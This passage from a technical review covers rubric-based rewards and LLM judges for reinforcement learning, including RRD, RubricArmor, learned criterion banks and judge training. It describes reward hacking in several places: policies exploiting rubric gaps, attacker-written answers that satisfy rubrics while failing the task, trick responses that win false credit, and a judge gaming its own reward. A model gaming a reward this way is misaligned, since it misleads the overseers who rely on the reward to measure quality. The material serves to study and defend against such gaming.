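Using a reference answer to write the generated rubrics improved the result by 3.9 points. A judge with a reference answer and no rubric did about as well as a judge with a rubric written without the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubrics as significantly better than the rating based on a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

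Physicians wrote the test criteria, so the gain doesn't come from scoring the policy on the rubrics that trained it. The test is still favorable because the training and test conversations come from the same benchmark. The reference answers probably do too, since HealthBench includes answers that clinicians have approved. A developer without such answers would have to use a model's answer as the reference, and any mistake in it could become a criterion.

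The one-point gap between the last two rows means little, because what appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% in one of the paper's comparisons and 37.2% in another.

A better generator can partly make up for a missing reference answer. Without reference answers, rubrics from o3-mini led to a score of 32.4% and those from GPT-4o led to 34.2%, which closes about half the gap to the 35.9% that o3-mini's rubrics achieved with reference answers. Model size alone helped little, as rubrics from Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%.

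Even with reference answers, the generator didn't write useful criteria about mistakes. Removing all of these pitfall criteria left the score at 37.2%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a generator can't easily anticipate what mistakes the policy will make. A reference answer doesn't help much with this, because it shows one good answer and no bad ones.

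### Splitting criteria that too many answers meet

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, give the generator several answers to the prompt. Their method, recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), looks for criteria that don't separate those answers:

1. A model reads the prompt and eight sample answers and proposes a rubric.
2. The judge checks every criterion against the eight answers. If more than two answers meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower ones.
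3. A filter rejects criteria that overlap with or contradict existing ones. It also rejects any criterion that favors answers from the small model Llama-3-8B over answers from GPT-4o.
4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filter has rejected 15 proposals.
5. A formula sets the weights, giving less weight to criteria that tend to agree with one another.

For instance, if all eight answers to the acidosis question recommend sodium bicarbonate, a criterion for recommending it doesn't help the judge pick the best one. The model might then add one criterion for the dose and another for the four-hour period. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

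The method rests on a bound on how often a rubric picks the wrong one of two answers. Each criterion casts a vote, +1 for one answer or −1 for the other. Its edge $\mu_k$ is its average vote for the better answer, so a criterion that is right 70% of the time has an edge of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Write $w$ for the list of weights, $\mu$ for the list of edges, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors, which records how large the errors are and how much they coincide. Then

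$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

The numerator measures the criteria's combined evidence, and the denominator measures how much their errors add up. Splitting is meant to add evidence. The comparison with Llama-3-8B should remove criteria with a negative edge, and the other filters and the weights should keep shared errors from accumulating.

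If all $m$ criteria have the same weight, the same edge $\mu$, errors with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and the same correlation $\rho$ between any two, the bound becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{m\,\mu^2}{2\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}\right)$$

If the edge is 0.4 and $\sigma$ is 1, the largest value possible for votes of ±1, going from 7 criteria to 20 lowers the bound from 57% to 20% when errors are independent. When errors have a correlation of 0.2, the bound falls only from 78% to 72%, and no number of criteria can bring it below 67%. Actual error rates can be well below these bounds. For example, seven independent votes that are each right 70% of the time would produce a wrong majority only 13% of the time, compared with the bound of 57%.

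The bound assumes that every criterion favors the better answer on average, but training can make this assumption false. Once the policy learns to satisfy a criterion without doing what the criterion was meant to encourage, the criterion may start to favor worse answers. The bound also applies to a fixed population of answers, so it can't predict how well a rubric will work after several hundred training updates.

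RRD's weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. If two of three criteria have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent, their relative weights are 0.73, 0.73 and 1. The two correlated criteria together count 1.45 times as much as the third, instead of twice as much with equal weights. Shen and colleagues have no labels showing which answer is better, so they estimate the correlations from the scores themselves. The formula therefore also reduces the weight of criteria that agree because both are right.

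### Where RRD's accuracy comes from

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. A judge should prefer the correct answer in each pair. In each column, the same model wrote the rubrics and applied them.

| Rubric | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 57.4% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 41.5% |
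| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 56.0% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 61.1% |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 64.8% |

The rubric written from the prompt alone made both judges worse than a coin flip. Ties may be part of the reason, because two answers from the same model will often meet the same generic criteria, and an answer wins only if its total is strictly higher.

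For GPT-4o, seeing sample answers accounts for 24 of the 30 points between the worst rubric and the best. Half of those samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they seem to matter a lot. RRD's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o, but only to 72.4% when they all came from Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that diverse styles of reasoning help the generator, but Gemini's answers alone worked almost as well as the mixture. A simpler explanation is that Gemini got more of the questions right, so its answers gave the generator the facts it needed. In that case, part of RRD's gain comes from access to correct answers, as does the gain from reference answers.

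The filter that compares GPT-4o with Llama-3-8B relies on the assumption that GPT-4o, the stronger model, gives the better answer. Suppose Llama-3-8B answers "I don't know" while GPT-4o gives a confident but wrong answer. The filter would then reject a criterion that rewards saying "I don't know". Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer caution, brevity or a refusal on some tasks. For those tasks, they recommend turning the filter off or comparing several strong models.

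In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran RRD with equal weights and found the kind of pattern this weakness would produce. Compared with rubrics written from the prompt alone, RRD raised accuracy from 62.0% to 72.6% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions and from 53.7% to 67.8% on its reasoning questions. On another benchmark, it lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 80.9% on safety pairs and from 64.4% to 60.0% on chat pairs. Yang and colleagues were testing a competing method and didn't check whether the filter caused the losses.

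Splitting can also distort a rubric. In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, a user wants the shortest possible email selling website speed improvements to online shops. The initial seven criteria include a limit of 100 words and a ban on unnecessary technical jargon. The final 30 include criteria for an analogy, statistics, case studies, an outline of the process and technical details such as caching. A vague criterion about concise language replaces the word limit. An email that met most of these criteria could hardly be short, so a policy trained on them would learn to ignore the user's clearest instruction.

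### A large rise in reward and a smaller rise in quality

Shen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 prompts from real users, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Under RRD, the reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen and 60% for Llama, compared with 10 to 20% under simpler rubrics.

These percentages aren't comparable, because each policy's reward comes from its own rubrics. For example, a rise from 0.20 to 0.52 is a 160% gain, while a rise from 0.80 to 0.92 is a 15% gain. The reward can rise by a larger percentage when few answers meet the criteria at first, and RRD is designed to find such criteria.

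Scores on outside benchmarks are a better guide. BiGGen Bench covers general tasks and has its own criteria for each prompt. HealthBench-Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench.

| Source of the reward | Qwen, BiGGen | Qwen, HealthBench-Hard | Llama, BiGGen | Llama, HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.9 | 55.9 | 67.0 | 37.1 |
| Judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 57.0 | 66.3 | 44.1 |
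| Rubric from sample answers | 79.2 | 59.3 | 66.9 | 47.2 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 82.8 | 61.7 | 71.1 | 49.3 |

RRD beat the simpler rubrics by 2.1 to 4.2 points. Neither benchmark uses RRD's rubrics, so this is reasonable evidence that better rubrics produced better policies. But both benchmarks score answers against written criteria, as the training reward does, so they can't show whether the policies also developed the faults that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubric, such as excessive length and more false claims.

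### Attacking the rubric before training

The sample answers in RRD are ordinary attempts at the task, but training reinforces any answer that scores well, including one that exploits a gap in the rubric. Yang and colleagues therefore look for these gaps in advance with a method called RubricArmor. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with it. The attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer full marks and a separate check, made without seeing the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious.

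A repair step then revises the rubric. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

One rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia got full marks, so the revised rubric also checked the location.

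Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite as the generator and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Average accuracy was 70.1% with rubrics written from the prompt alone and 77.1% with RubricArmor. The average number of criteria barely changed, rising from 4.4 to 4.7 on JudgeBench, so the gain didn't come from longer rubrics.

Most of the improvement depended on the attacker writing an answer that met the rubric despite a deliberate flaw. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate flaw. The weak result for described flaws fits *RubricBench*'s finding that models gain little from revising their own rubrics. A model may miss a gap when it reads the rubric but notice it when a bad answer gets full marks.

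How much the attacks help also depends on the task. On JudgeBench, with the original generator, ordinary rubrics reached 62.1% accuracy and RubricArmor reached 73.6%. Ordinary rubrics from a stronger generator, GLM-5.1, reached 85.4%, even though the judge was still GPT-4.1-mini. A stronger model can probably solve more of the questions and put the correct answers into the rubric.

Stronger generators had no such advantage on Chat-Hard, a set of pairs in which the worse answer subtly departs from the instructions. Ordinary rubrics from five generators scored between 72.6% and 75.8%, with GLM-5.1's scoring lowest. RubricArmor raised all five to between 78.0% and 80.5%. Attacks therefore seem useful for finding requirements that a more capable generator may miss on its own.

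### Does better judging lead to better training?

Yang and colleagues also used five of these methods to train three small Qwen policies on 2,000 prompts from real users. This allows a direct comparison of a rubric's accuracy on answer pairs with its value as a reward. The last three columns of the table show averages over the three policies. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4.1, judging without a prompt-specific rubric, prefers the policy's answer to another model's, after correcting for length.

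| Rubric method | Accuracy on pairs | BiGGen | AlpacaEval win rate | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 69.3 | 28.2% | 29.8 |
| Prompt alone | 70.1% | 69.8 | 30.0% | 30.3 |
| TICK | 71.0% | 70.3 | 29.5% | 30.6 |
| RocketEval | 73.0% | 70.4 | 30.4% | 31.4 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% | 71.3 | 32.2% | 31.0 |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% | 72.0 | 33.5% | 32.4 |

More accurate rubrics generally led to better policies. The order is the same on BiGGen Bench, and the other two columns each swap one neighboring pair. The effect shrinks along the way, since a gain of 7 points in accuracy corresponds to about 2 points on BiGGen Bench and HealthBench-Hard and 3.4 points on AlpacaEval. (Yang and colleagues score HealthBench-Hard differently from Shen and colleagues, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable.)

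The AlpacaEval result is especially useful because the benchmark doesn't score answers against a list of criteria. The policies tested on it won more often than before training, even after the correction for length. In contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy usually lost when judges compared answers without a rubric.

But the runs were short. Three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128 is about 47 updates, whereas the medical policy trained against a weak judge didn't begin to decline until after step 200. Yang and colleagues describe their evidence against reward hacking as indirect. They didn't measure how much undeserved credit the policies received, and they give no margins of error, though some of the differences are below one point. The test judge, GPT-4.1, is also closely related to the training judge and may share some of its preferences.

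On HealthBench-Hard, RubricArmor raised the two Qwen2.5 policies' completeness scores by 2.7 and 4.8 points, but their accuracy scores by only 0.4 and 2.4. For Qwen3-4B, accuracy improved slightly more than completeness. This is mixed evidence on whether attacking the rubric corrects its usual bias toward coverage.

The method also uses one model as the attacker, quality checker, repairer and reviewer, so a requirement that this model doesn't recognize can be missed at every step. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes by the quality checker can end up in the rubric. Using different models for these roles would be an obvious next test.

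### Learning criteria from labelled pairs

Labelled pairs can get around that blind spot, because the label supplies a judgment that the generator may not have reached. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 36,600 pairs from a preference dataset, after removing examples that overlapped with their tests. For each pair, a model proposed criteria to distinguish the better answer from the worse one, and the researchers merged these into a bank of about 1,000.

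The method doesn't write a new rubric for each prompt. A small neural network reads the prompt and selects criteria from the bank. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to a prompt $x$, the score is

$$F(x,a,b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x,a,b)$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the network's estimate of how relevant criterion $i$ is to the prompt, and $w_i$ is the criterion's general importance. The judge supplies $z_i$, which runs from −1.25 to 1.25. It is the sum of ±1 if the two verdicts differ and ±0.25 for the judge's preference between the answers on that criterion. If $F$ is positive, the method ranks $a$ higher.

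Suppose the criterion "stays within the request" has a combined weight of 0.6 and "clear structure" has 0.3. Only $a$ stays within the request, so $z$ is 1.25 on that criterion. Both answers pass on structure, but the judge slightly prefers $b$, so $z$ is −0.25. The total is 0.75 − 0.075 = 0.675, so $a$ wins.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce $\log(1+e^{-F})$, where $a$ is the answer labelled better. This loss is 1.31 when $F$ is −1, 0.69 when it is 0, and 0.13 when it is 2, so pairs that the rubric gets wrong or barely gets right influence the weights most. A model then writes new answers that are plausible but inferior for these close cases and proposes criteria to tell the answers apart. The name comes from support vector machines, a type of classifier whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it.

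On *RubricBench*, the judge GPT-OSS-120B scored 59.0% with its own rubrics, 82.8% with six criteria from the bank, and 83.1% with human-written rubrics. RRD scored 57.6% in the same test. The bank also worked with judges that weren't used to build it, including GPT-4o-mini, which scored 80.3%.

This is the largest improvement in judging of any method here. The labels alone don't explain it, because Skywork, a conventional reward model trained on human preferences, scored only 61.0%. Replacing the learned weights on the six criteria with equal weights lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 64.3%, so a developer who copied the criteria without the weights would lose most of the gain.

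Although the bank nearly tied with human rubrics, it may not contain the same knowledge, because the two mostly failed on different pairs. Both were right on 69.6% of pairs, close to the 68.8% expected if their errors were unrelated, and both were wrong on only 3.7%. This suggests that combining them could catch more errors. The bank was also clearly worse on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5% for human rubrics.

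One failure would be a serious problem in training. A user asked for a polished version of a personal introduction for graduate school. One answer gave the revised text, and the other only listed suggestions for improving it, but the suggestions scored higher on the bank's criteria for bullet structure and coherence. Viswanathan and colleagues' policy exploited a similar gap by writing overviews of answers instead of the answers.

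Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the bank improves a trained policy. When answers were scored separately, as GRPO normally requires, the bank's accuracy on *RubricBench* was 79.7%, still far above that of self-written rubrics. But its advantage over using no rubric was confined to hard pairs. Averaged over the categories of three more general benchmarks, the bank scored 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric. The judge's own rubrics lowered its average to 78.5%.

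### Changing the rubric during training

All these methods finish the rubric before training starts, but the policy's answers change during training. A fixed rubric can therefore become useless even if it has no errors. Once all four answers to a prompt meet all five criteria, their rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing more from that prompt. A fixed rubric also can't penalize a new fault that the policy develops if no criterion covers it.

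Updating the rubric can restore the training signal when all the answers earn the same reward. If four answers meet all five criteria and the generator adds a sixth of equal weight that two of them fail, the rewards for those two fall to 0.83. GRPO then gives them an advantage of −1 and the other two an advantage of +1.

Yang and colleagues describe two ways of changing rubrics during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) derives new criteria by comparing the policy's answers with reference answers. In *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the rubric generator and the policy develop together within each training step. Yu and colleagues also trained their audio model on changing rubrics, but its reward had other parts, so we can't credit its gains to the changing rubrics alone.

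Changing the rubric during training also has risks. A generator that must find some difference between similar answers may choose a trivial one, and training will then reward it as strongly as an important one. GRPO gives the same advantages of +1 and −1 whether the sixth criterion forbids an invented drug interaction or asks for a closing summary. If new criteria replace old ones, the policy may also lose qualities that the rubric no longer rewards.

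The reward also becomes harder to interpret. In the example, the average reward falls from 1 to 0.92 although the answers haven't changed. A developer can't tell from the reward alone whether the policy got worse or the rubric got stricter. Using one fixed set of criteria to score answers from different stages of training would help, provided those criteria are never used as the reward.

Yang and colleagues add that updating a rubric during training can address only faults that the policy has already produced. By then, training may have reinforced them for some time. RubricArmor looks for such faults before training, but its attacker may miss some that later appear in the policy. The two approaches could be combined.

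### Do experts need to write the rubrics?

Human-written rubrics improved judging by 22 to 28 points on *RubricBench*. But when Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a policy, physicians' rubrics produced no better results than rubrics generated from reference answers, even though the physicians' rubrics had the advantage of coming from the same benchmark as the test.

One reason may be that the generated rubrics contained expert knowledge from the reference answers, whereas the generators in *RubricBench* were given only the prompt. The judge's mistakes could also have hidden some of the difference, because GPT-4o-mini makes many even with a correct rubric, and a more precise criterion helps little if the judge misapplies it.

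Human rubrics contain errors too. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a polite email saying that they had no partners yet and would follow up later. The human rubric rewarded complete information and favored a longer reply that brought up language practice sessions, which the user hadn't mentioned. The learned bank's criteria penalized unrequested content and favored the short reply.

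For a developer with limited access to experts, this evidence favors asking them for good reference answers before asking them to write every criterion. The case is weaker for tasks that depend on a refusal or an unstated limit, such as the safety pairs on which human rubrics still beat the learned bank by almost nine points. Gunjal and colleagues tested only medical conversations, so their experiment doesn't show whether reference answers would close that gap.

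## How far can a better judge reduce the problem?

A mid-sized judge can be trained to match frontier models' verdicts on about 95% of criteria, and it costs far less than using those models throughout training. Training on preference labels can also improve a judge. So can having it grade its own reasoning, but too much of this self-grading makes the judge worse again. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. There is less evidence that any of these methods produces a better policy. The gains over simpler methods are mostly one to three points, and only one of the experiments below isolates the effect of improving the judge.

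### Letting a program check what it can

Some criteria need little judgment once the relevant value in the answer has been found. In the acidosis rubric, a program can compare the recommended dose with 150 milliequivalents, but it can't check whether the answer explains why the first dose is only a partial correction. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to a model that answers questions about images.

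The rubric generator marks each criterion that depends on a specific value, such as a number, a time, a list or a position in the image. For these criteria, a language model copies the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The generator can't present a judgment as a value, for instance by having the model return "true" if the answer describes a scene correctly. For the other criteria, the same language model judges the answer and gives no credit, half credit or full credit. A program could check about 61% of the criteria used to train this model.

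The model extracts a value without access to the correct one, so it can't copy that. It doesn't get the image in either role, because with the image it might work out the answer itself and credit a response that never gave it.

One question asks which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. One response discussed the "main heat exchange vessel" at length but never named the boiler. An ordinary judge gave it full credit because the description fitted a boiler. The extracting model found no name to copy, so the program gave it zero.

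### Learning from frontier models' verdicts

To train the judge, Yu and colleagues had several frontier models score each answer and used the median credit as the label. If three models give 0, 1 and 1, the label is 1, so one unusual verdict has no effect. They then rewarded the judge for matching the labels, extracting the right values and returning its verdicts in a valid format. The table shows percentages on 1,000 test answers with 3,148 criteria.

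| Judge | Right procedure for the criterion | Right credit where judgment is needed | Right on all counts, per criterion | Every criterion right, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 82.0 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Trained to imitate the frontier models | 100.0 | 91.4 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 100.0 | 93.1 | 95.0 | 87.3 |

Imitation works nearly as well as reinforcement learning, and some of the improvement over the untrained model comes from following the procedure rather than from judging better. The labels also come from models, so the 95% figure measures agreement with frontier judges, not with people. If most of those judges make the same mistake, the median label will contain it and the trained judge will learn it.

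A more revealing test used 1,000 deliberately bad responses. Some discussed the problem without giving a final answer, some were irrelevant, others were wrong but plausible, and others used tricks that had fooled judges in an earlier search. The table shows how often different versions of the system gave false credit and how accurate they were on ordinary responses.

| Version | Accuracy, ordinary responses | False credit, no final answer | False credit, plausible but wrong | False credit, tricks |
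|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Model also sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Model also sees the correct values | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No checking program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

On ordinary responses, the four versions are almost equally accurate, and the one without a checking program scores highest. Only the bad responses show that it is easier to fool. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on ordinary responses could therefore pick the one easiest for a policy to exploit.

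The program doesn't reliably prevent false credit, either. On responses that used the tricks, the full method gave false credit on 21.4% of the criteria with extracted values and 13.7% of those that needed judgment. One trick was to reason correctly and then choose the wrong final answer, which may have led the model to extract a value from the reasoning instead of the final answer.

Yu and colleagues then used the method to train Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with GRPO on three datasets. Its average score on 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the dataset. Training that rewarded only a correct final answer reached 76.4 to 77.4, which was 0.8 to 1.7 points lower than the rubric method. Scores also tended to hold up for longer during training with rubrics.

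This comparison doesn't show how much the better judge contributed, because the rubric method also rewarded intermediate steps, spread out scores that were close together, and gave no reward to an answer that failed an essential criterion. That last rule keeps minor strengths from making up for a serious fault, but a good answer can get no reward if the judge wrongly fails it on one essential criterion. The researchers also used the 15 benchmarks to pick each method's best checkpoint, which makes both sets of results look somewhat better than they would on new tests.

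### Training the generator and the judge together

A judge trained this way still has to work with whatever rubric it gets. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, instead train the generator and the judge to work together. Their method, Rubric-ARM, uses two copies of Qwen3-8B and pairs of answers with a label for the preferred one. Both copies first learn by imitating synthetic examples. Training then alternates between two phases:

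1. The generator stays fixed and writes one rubric per prompt. The judge uses it to compare the two answers and earns reward for choosing the labelled one, with a bonus for addressing every criterion.
2. The judge stays fixed and the generator writes several rubrics per prompt. A rubric earns 1 if the judge chooses the labelled answer with it, and 0 otherwise.

If the rubric generator and the judge changed at the same time, neither would have a stable target. A rubric that earned a reward at one step might earn nothing at the next because the judge had changed, and the judge would be learning to apply criteria that the generator would soon stop writing.

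Xu and colleagues analyze the problem through the variance of the training updates, which measures how much they fluctuate by chance. Let $p(r)$ be the probability that the judge chooses the labelled answer when using rubric $r$, and let $u(r)$ be the change to the generator that would make this rubric more likely. The variance of the generator's update is

$$E\left[p(r)\,(1-p(r))\,\lVert u(r)\rVert^2\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(p(r)\,u(r)\right)$$

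The first term is noise from the judge's verdicts, and it shrinks as the judge becomes more reliable. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.24 at $p = 0.6$ to 0.09 at $p = 0.9$, which is a reason to train the judge first. The second term comes from differences between rubrics, and it is absent while the judge is being trained because the rubric is fixed during that phase.

This evidence supports training the judge first more than it supports alternating. The proof compares the noise in the two phases, under an assumption about the relative size of their updates, and doesn't compare alternating with simultaneous training. The ablation only reversed the order of the phases, which lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. About 70% of that drop came from one of the ten test sets, on precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%.

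Averaged over those ten sets, untrained Qwen3-8B was right on 58.9% of pairs when it both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. An earlier pair of models trained only by imitation reached 70.1%, and alternating training added another 4.7 points. The larger commercial model Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 78.5%. Rubric-ARM takes 33.5 seconds for 100 prompts, compared with 105 seconds for the imitation-only pair, which typically writes longer rubrics.

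When used as a reward, Rubric-ARM compares each of the policy's answers with one reference answer, in both orders. An answer scores 1 if it wins both comparisons, 0.5 if it wins one, and 0 if it wins neither. GRPO with this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on tests of instruction following and human preference from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when the reward came from the reasoning judge RM-R1. The policy also improved on IFEval, where programs check the answers, so the gain isn't limited to higher ratings from model judges. On IFEval's strictest measure, the score rose from 72.5 to 76.2 with Rubric-ARM and to 73.6 with RM-R1.

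### Can the pair learn the same mistake?

The generator and the judge can learn the same mistake, because both earn their main reward for agreeing with the same labels. Suppose people preferred the longer answer in 70% of the training pairs. A generator that always asked for "thorough coverage" and a judge that always credited the longer answer with it would match the labels 70% of the time without checking whether either answer was correct. The judge might also learn to treat a vague criterion as a cue for something the criterion doesn't mention. The rubric would then look reasonable to a person but work only with that judge.

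Rubric-ARM also scored higher than the imitation-only pair on a benchmark of writing preferences from outside its training data (63.2% versus 60.3%). This is some evidence that the gain doesn't come from a convention that works only on the training examples. It could still come from a bias that the benchmark's annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers. A more direct test would give the rubrics to people or an unrelated judge and check whether the rubrics still lead to the right choice.

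These results also don't show how accurate the judge is on single criteria, because its task is to choose between two answers.

### A judge that grades its own reasoning

*RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubrics fixed and removes outside labels from the judge's reward. The judge evaluates an answer eight times, each time giving reasons and a verdict on each criterion. A copy of the same model then reads each evaluation and scores its verdicts and reasoning from 0 to 4. Training favors the higher-scoring evaluations and updates the copy after every step. After training, the judge evaluates each answer once, without the copy's review.

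A first version failed because the copy also answered yes or no for each criterion, which let the judge hack its own reward, much as a policy does. Training made "yes" more common in both roles, so the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70 while accuracy stayed at 73%. When the copy gave the 0-to-4 score instead, accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

The next table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for Qwen3.5-9B. ProfBench contains professional tasks with about 29 expert-written criteria each.

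| Test | Untrained | Selected checkpoint (step 130) | End of training (step 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria used to monitor training | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| HealthBench | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| ProfBench | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |

The 9-billion-parameter judge gained a lot on the monitoring set but only 3.4 points on HealthBench and 1.6 on ProfBench, and it had lost most or all of those smaller gains by the end of training. The selected checkpoint of the larger Qwen3.6-27B gained 1.1 points on HealthBench and 1.5 on ProfBench. The HealthBench improvement may also be smaller than it looks. The 9-billion-parameter judge's score rose only from 65.4 to 66.3 on a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and counts every physician's label.

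The method still needs some human labels to decide when to stop. Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts with about 250 human-checked criteria and calculated

$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3}$$

where $A$ is the judge's accuracy and $e$ is the average error in the copy's scores, as a fraction of the 0-to-4 scale. The error counts double because training compares two evaluations at a time, and both scores may be wrong. Stopping where $V$ peaked left the judge an average of 1.2 points below its best results on four outside tests. Choosing the step with the highest accuracy on the monitoring set would have left it 5.4 points below.

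Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge learns better from an updated copy of itself than from a larger outside model, but their results are mixed. When a fixed 27-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning, the judge did much worse on HealthBench (79.8%) but slightly better on RubricBench (79.9% compared with 79.1%) and on a test of summaries.

They also ran the clearest experiment on whether a better judge helps a policy. They used the judge to label pairs of answers before and after its training, then trained Qwen3.6-27B on each set of labels with otherwise identical settings. Scores on all three tests were 1.6 to 2.4 points higher with the trained judge's labels than with the untrained judge's. On GPQA, which has an answer key, the policy scored 80.9 before training, 79.0 with the untrained judge's labels and 81.5 with the trained judge's. The experiment used direct preference optimization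 rather than GRPO, so it doesn't show how reliable the judge would remain over a long run as the policy changes.

### What a vote can and cannot fix

Liu and colleagues also tried rewarding the judge for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, which reinforces a mistake when most of the attempts share it. The judge's accuracy on the monitoring set ended at 56.5%, below the untrained judge's 60.8%.

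The same problem limits voting among different judges. Suppose each of three judges is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two err together:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the error rate stays at 10%. If all three get the same 5% of cases wrong and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time, and even a hundred judges that shared those mistakes could not get below 5%. Real judges probably fall between fully independent and identical errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated another judge's errors more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

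*Autorubric* offers majority voting, weighted voting, a strict rule that credits a criterion only if all judges accept it, and a loose rule that credits it if any judge does. Requiring three judges to agree may suit training better than evaluation. If each judge makes independent errors 10% of the time in each direction, this rule lowers the false-positive rate to 0.1% but raises the false-negative rate to 27.1%. The factor $1-a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two error rates, falls from 0.80 for one judge to about 0.73, whereas a majority vote raises it to 0.94. With random errors, learning would therefore be slower under the strict rule, but a policy would have to fool all three judges to earn false credit. Neither rule protects against a weakness that all three judges share.

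The measured benefits of repeated voting by the same model are small. *Autorubric* tested it on 480 ratings of chatbot answers, most of them on scales with several levels. Voting raised Gemini-3-Flash's exact agreement with the reference labels by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1 points. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's by 2.1 to 5.4 points, but that model's agreement was only 19.4% without voting.

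A panel of all three models agreed with the labels 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini alone. The two weaker judges could outvote Gemini. The panel's total scores were slightly closer to the correct ones, so its errors may have been more frequent but smaller. Each setup ran only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

Rubric-ARM gained more consistently from voting. Taking the majority of five judgments raised its average accuracy from 74.8% to 76.2%, but required about five times as much judging.

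### Why developers still use weak judges

In a training run, the judge gives one verdict per criterion for every answer. The *Autorubric* run used 32 prompts per step, 8 answers per prompt and an average of 7.44 criteria per answer, which makes about 1,900 verdicts per step and 95,000 over 50 steps. The verdicts cost about $12 in total, or roughly 13 cents per thousand.

A larger run soon becomes expensive. With 128 prompts per step, 16 answers, 10 criteria and 450 steps, the judge has to give

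$$128 \times 16 \times 10 \times 450 \approx 9.2 \text{ million verdicts}$$

At the same price, that would cost about $1,160. When *Autorubric* compared judges on research reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost five to six times as much as Gemini-3-Flash. At that ratio, the larger run would cost $5,800 to $7,000 with one expensive judge and $17,400 to $20,900 with three. Longer answers would cost more to judge, and each new experiment would add the same expense again.

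Judging all ten criteria in one call would greatly reduce the cost, but judges tend to be less accurate that way. Training a small judge looks like a better option. Labelling the roughly 58,000 criteria in Yu and colleagues' training set with three frontier models would take about 175,000 verdicts, less than 2% of the number in the larger run. The resulting judge could be used in many runs, though it would need new labels if the policy began writing answers unlike those the judge was trained on.

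A developer could also save the expensive judge for the verdicts that matter most. *Autorubric* suggests using several judges only when confidence is low. In GRPO, rechecking the highest-scoring answers may make more sense, because false credit does the most damage there. Rechecking the top 2 of 16 answers would cost an eighth as much as rechecking all 16. It would miss good answers that the cheap judge marked too low. None of these papers tests it as a training method.

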